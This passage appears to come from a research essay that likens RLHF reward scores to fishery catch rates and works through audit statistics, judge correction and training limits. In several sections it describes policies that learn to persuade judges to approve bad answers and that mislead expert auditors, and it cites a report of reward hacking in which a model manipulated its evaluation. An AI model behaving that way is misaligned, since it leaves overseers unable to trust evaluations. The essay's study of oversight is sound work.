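| Catch rate | Reward score, or the judges' approval rate | Judges can approve bad answers, but boats can't catch absent fish |
| Catchability | How readily a judge approves an answer of a given quality | The policy can learn to raise it |
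| Availability | How much of the range of relevant answers the policy still writes | Developers can get missing answers from other models |
| Fishing effort | Optimisation against the reward model | Developers can undo it |
| Independent survey | Expert audit of randomly chosen answers | A policy can fool experts too |

A simple formula links approval to quality:

approval rate = share good × approval of good answers + share bad × approval of bad answers

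Suppose judges approve 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If the share of good answers halves from 80% to 40%, the approval rate falls by less than a third, from 78% to 54%, much like a hyperstable catch rate. If the policy also learns to win approval for 70% of its bad answers, the approval rate stays at 78%. That 70% is realistic for some tasks, since readers in the story experiment by Wen and colleagues accepted about 70% of wrong answers after RLHF with a general reward model.

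### Where the comparison breaks down

Fisheries probably understate how badly an index can fail under optimisation, because fish gain nothing by keeping catch rates high. In the Camp Lake experiment, catch rates were hyperstable because anglers fished where bass like to live. RLHF rewards a policy for anything that raises its score, including exploiting the reward model's mistakes. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* found that optimising an imperfect reward past a critical point often lowers true performance, across a wide range of environments and reward functions. The nearest equivalent in fisheries is effort creep, but skippers buy better equipment to catch more fish, and the distorted index is a side effect.

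The direction of the error also differs. A scientist who knew β could correct a hyperstable catch rate, but no single β would correct a reward score, because the score first rises with quality and then keeps rising while quality falls.

Developers have two advantages over fishery managers. They can compute the exact probability that a policy assigned to each sampled answer, whereas fisheries scientists have to estimate why boats went where they did. They can also save and restore a policy, which nobody can do with a fish stock.

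Both advantages have limits. Developers know how likely the policy was to produce a text, but not how likely a user was to rate it. Restoring an old policy doesn't bring back users who left or remove the newer policy's answers from other training data. Going back can also lose progress. Asghari and colleagues found that restoring a version from before a collapse gave worse results than preventing the collapse with their modified training signal.

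### Reweighting old answers and surveying fixed ones

Importance weighting is similar to standardising catch rates, because both adjust existing records and fail where those records have gaps. The direct evidence for importance weighting is encouraging but unclear, because the 2025 study that tested it used weights very close to 1.

Drawing answers from a mix of saved policies would make larger weights safer. Suppose a quarter of the answers come from each of four policies, including the latest. The mix then produces any given answer at least a quarter as often as the latest policy does, so no answer needs a weight above 4 and no pair needs a weight above 16, compared with about 600 million for the pair of long answers in the earlier example. However, the limit stops applying once training changes the policy again, and three quarters of the labels go to answers from older policies.

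Developers could also use old policies as a fixed survey of the judges. They would keep one policy unchanged and show new judges its answers to the same kinds of prompts every month. Because the policy's true quality stays constant, a rise in its approval rate would mean that the judges had changed. This would detect judges becoming more lenient, but not a trick that only the latest policy had learned.

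No published experiment seems to use a fixed mix of policies in this way over several rounds of RLHF. Kim and colleagues proposed combining the latest policy's answers with a fixed, varied set, but did not test the idea on language models.

A survey also has to control who judges what. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar think the best design is an experiment that randomly assigns prompts and answers to a representative group of people. Where that isn't possible, they suggest asking users to explain their choices, which could reveal differences in what users want.

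### Does it help to choose informative pairs?

A fixed mix of policies covers only what those policies tend to write. Exploration widens that coverage by seeking out answers or comparisons about which the reward model is uncertain. This greatly reduced the number of labels needed in simulations by Asghari and colleagues, but other experiments have had less favourable results.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared random and active selection for direct preference optimisation on the policy's latest answers. Their active method chose prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then pairs of answers with a large difference in the reward implied by the policy's probabilities. This did not consistently improve win rate, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Its clearest benefit was stability. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness,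 random selection sometimes led to a collapse in general ability, while active selection kept average ability almost unchanged.

The two studies measured uncertainty differently. Asghari and colleagues used a separate reward model with 100 small predictors, and could not get competitive results from methods without a reward model. Oh and colleagues relied on the policy's own probabilities, which may be a poor guide to what judges want. They also tested only one active method, on models with at most 7 billion parameters.

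*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared more selection rules, using answers from a fixed pool of 30 models. A language model labelled the chosen pairs. The team then trained a policy and a reward model separately on each dataset. The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points.

| Rule for choosing a pair | Policy, average of four tests | Reward model accuracy |
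|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always the same large and small model | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Selecting for uncertainty produced a worse policy than random selection, and its small advantage for the reward model was within the variation the team expected by chance. Comparing two likely winners worked badly for both the policy and the reward model, probably because the answers were too similar. Choosing pairs with a large plausible gap worked well for both. This rule uses an optimistic estimate for one answer and a pessimistic estimate for the other, so it can still select an excellent answer whose estimated reward is too low but uncertain.

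In the last row, pairs from the same two models produced the best policy but by far the weakest reward model. A dataset with such narrow sources can therefore work well for one round of policy training but give a reward model too little information about other answers.

Theory also suggests that the target of exploration matters. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that some methods that favour answers with optimistic reward estimates explore inefficiently. It proposes directing exploration at uncertainty about the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. The proof covers a simplified setting in which the prompt does not vary.

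Active selection creates the same tradeoff as a fish survey that favours dense sites. The chosen pairs may be good for learning, but they don't represent the policy's usual answers, so averaging over them can't measure its quality. Developers who want to both train the reward model and measure the policy need to set aside some labels for randomly chosen answers.

### Pairs that differ in one trait

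Developers can also create comparisons that the policy would rarely produce, such as controlled pairs that differ in only one trait. These pairs serve the same purpose as records of different boats fishing under the same conditions.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested this with a method called Crome in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. They used a language model to identify qualities that matter for each question, such as accuracy, and to rewrite answers to improve or weaken one quality at a time. They also matched pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labelled them as ties. Neither answer helps with the new question, so the tie trains the reward model not to give credit for style alone.

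Crome raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma reward model with Bradley–Terry training from 79.1% to 85.5% on a public test set. An earlier method of adding artificial pairs reached 83.5%. Each reward model also selected the best of 32 answers. In GPT-4's comparisons, Crome's selection won on 44.8% of prompts and the ordinary reward model's on 21.9%, with ties on the rest.

This is direct evidence that controlled pairs can improve a reward model, but the test used only light optimisation. Choosing the best of 32 answers moves the distribution by at most about 2.5 nats, while the policies in some of the reinforcement learning experiments moved by 100 nats or more. Longer training could expose other weaknesses, as it did when Baldo and colleagues corrected a list of known bad habits.

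Rewriting an answer to make it more accurate may also make it longer, which brings back the confounding the pair was supposed to remove. Since a language model decides which qualities matter, the reward model may also inherit the language model's mistakes. Having people judge a random sample of the pairs would test for both problems.

### Answers whose quality is already known

A scientist who releases a known number of tagged fish can learn what share of them boats catch. Developers can measure their judges in a similar way, by mixing in answers that they already know to be right or wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use such answers to correct an approval rate:

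true share good = (approval rate − approval of bad answers) / (approval of good answers − approval of bad answers)

If judges approve 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, an approval rate of 66% means that (66 − 30)/(90 − 30), or 60%, of the answers are good.

The correction works only while those two rates stay the same. Suppose the policy becomes more persuasive and judges start to approve 50% of its bad answers. If 60% of its answers are still good, the approval rate rises to 74%. Developers who use the old rates would conclude that 73% of the answers are good, although the true share is still 60%. This is equivalent to an unnoticed rise in catchability. Known-answer items therefore have to include recent answers from the policy, not just mistakes collected before training.

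*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's reliability can differ greatly depending on which model it judges. The correction for the judge's errors divides by the gap between its approval rates for right and wrong answers. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, this gap was 38 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 but only 9 for Gemma 3. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler compared different models rather than successive versions of one policy, but a policy that changes a lot in training could cause the same error.

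The method saves expert labour only if the judge is fairly good. Suppose 60% of answers are good and developers want a 95% confidence interval 10 points wide. If the judge approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, Lee and colleagues' variance formula implies that developers need about 560 known-answer items, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. They would need only about 370 items if experts labelled a random sample directly. If the judge approves 95% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, about 95 known-answer items are enough. Lee and colleagues also give an example that needs about 200, but its estimated share of good answers is zero, so the part of the interval below zero doesn't count.

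Tests with known answers can also reveal damage that judges miss. When Oh and colleagues trained policies against a weak judge, the win rate often exceeded 90% while average accuracy on seven standard tests fell by more than 10%. This is good evidence for keeping such tests out of training. But the tests mainly cover knowledge and reasoning, so a policy could pass them all and still give flattering advice.

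### What does an expert audit cost?

For open-ended answers, someone has to judge quality directly. The closest equivalent of an independent fish survey is an audit in which experts examine a random sample of answers, with enough time to check the facts, and their verdicts are not used for training.

Suppose 80% of the answers that ordinary judges approve are truly good, and developers want to know if this share falls to 70%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of expert labels they need in each period is approximately

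(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² = 290

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the required chance of detection. Smaller falls take far more data to detect.

| Fall in the share of approved answers that are good | Expert labels per period |
|---|---|
| From 80% to 60% | 80 |
| From 80% to 70% | 290 |
| From 80% to 75% | 1,090 |
| From 80% to 78% | 6,500 |

If each answer takes an expert 20 minutes, 290 labels take about 97 hours. The number of labels needed stays the same whether the policy writes a thousand answers a day or a billion, so a large developer can easily pay for the experts' time.

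Some complications increase the number of labels needed. With ten independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, and reducing it to 5% takes about 490 labels per period. If experts misjudge one in ten good answers and one in ten bad ones, a fall from 80% to 70% looks like a fall from 74% to 66%, and detecting it takes about 510 labels. If the policy learns to mislead the experts too, even a much larger sample may not help.

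An audit of average quality can easily miss rare failures. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for office work, describes an audit of 4,352 complete task records that confirmed four cases of reward hacking, in which the model manipulated its evaluation. A random sample of 290 records would have had only a 23% chance of including any of them. All four cases came from repeated attempts at the same task, so a sample with only one attempt per task would have been even more likely to miss them. As with clumped fish, developers may need a targeted search to find such cases and a random sample to estimate how common they are.

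No controlled experiment seems to compare RLHF with and without a held-out expert audit. The nearest case is the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI launched despite its expert testers' doubts, so auditors also need the authority to stop a release.

### How an audit loses its independence

The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) can use gene tagging to set quotas without biasing the data, because a quota doesn't make tuna appear more numerous than they are. An audit of a policy is easier to bias, since developers can select or train the policy based on the audit's results.

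Even choosing between versions introduces a bias. Suppose developers audit ten versions with 290 labels each, and in every version 70% of the approved answers are truly good. The best result will average about 74% by luck, so developers need a fresh audit of the winner. Asghari and colleagues similarly used one set of 1,000 prompts to choose settings and another for the final evaluation. The same simulated judge scored both sets, so the second set protected against choosing settings that happened to do well on the first prompts, but not against flaws in the judge.

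Repeated attempts also weaken an audit. Suppose an audit detects a bad version 80% of the time. If developers make a superficial change after every failure and try again, the bad version has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

The problem is worse when audit verdicts become part of the reward. The policy can then learn to produce whatever the experts approve, including what they approve by mistake. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked once training used it. The audit in *Occamy-1.0* also affects development, because confirmed cases are used to update the automatic detectors. This makes the detectors more useful, but a later fall in detected cases could mean that the model cheats less or that it cheats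 in ways the detectors miss.

Adding a stronger judge may improve the reward without providing an independent check on it. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), a more capable language model judges the pairs on which the reward model is least certain. Its verdicts are used directly in policy training, so they don't serve as an independent check, and errors that the reward model makes confidently never reach the stronger judge.

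Developers can use an audit's labels to repair the reward model if they then treat those labels as training data and draw a new sample for the next audit. Using different experts for that audit also reduces the risk that the policy has learned one group's blind spots. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues more generally that oversight systems must be able to detect when their own instruments are becoming less accurate. An audit could do this by having a second panel spend much longer on a small share of the same answers.

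### Simulating the whole loop

Management strategy evaluation carries over well because developers can rerun training as often as they can afford. The gold-model experiments on iterated RLHF already simulate the whole loop, but they don't model judges becoming easier to persuade.

For example, suppose developers release each new version only if its approval rate is higher than the last one's. Suppose also that judges approve 90% of good answers and that each version is slightly worse than the one before.

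| Version | Share of good answers | Approval if judges stay the same | Approval if judges are swayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| 2 | 78% | 76.8% | 79.0% |
| 3 | 76% | 75.6% | 80.4% |
| 4 | 74% | 74.4% | 82.2% |

In the third column, judges approve 30% of bad answers from every version, and the rule correctly blocks each new version. In the last column, this share rises by 10 percentage points with each version, and the rule releases them all. The rule would have passed a simulation that included only the first kind of judge.

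Taylor and colleagues tested quota rules for porbeagle sharks over a wide range of β because nobody knew the true value. Developers could test release rules over a similar range of assumptions about judges. Oh and colleagues did part of this by repeating their experiments with several judges of very different ability, but no published study seems to have tested a complete RLHF procedure while varying the judges' persuadability in a controlled way.

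### How far should training go between audits?

A limit on KL divergence is the closest equivalent of a catch quota. Early stopping preserved the gains in the majority-vote experiments, which is direct evidence that limits on optimisation help.

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning gives a rough idea of how much room for error there is. If x is the policy's distance from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence) divided by the distance at which true quality peaks, then

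share of the best possible gain = x × (1 − ln x)

| KL divergence compared with the best value | Share of the best gain that remains |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% |
| 1.44 times | 98% |
| 2.25 times | 89% |
| 4 times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | None |

Small overshoots do little harm, but an audit may not detect them. Suppose training raises the share of good answers from 60% to a peak of 80%, after which the share falls according to the formula. An audit with 290 labels can reliably detect a fall of 10 points, or half the gain. By then, the KL divergence is about 4.6 times its value at the peak. An audit of this size can therefore prevent a severe decline but can't find the best place to stop.

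Under the same formula, stopping at a quarter of the best KL divergence keeps 85% of the gain, so caution sacrifices fairly little. Caution also helped the porbeagle rules, which were robust partly because they started with small catches. But developers don't know the best KL divergence in advance, and the formula comes from experiments with a judge that no policy could influence.

Quality can fall much more suddenly than this smooth curve suggests, as the amount of motion did in the CORE video experiments. Developers therefore also need to limit the number of steps between audits and save the policy often enough to be able to return to a version from just before a collapse.
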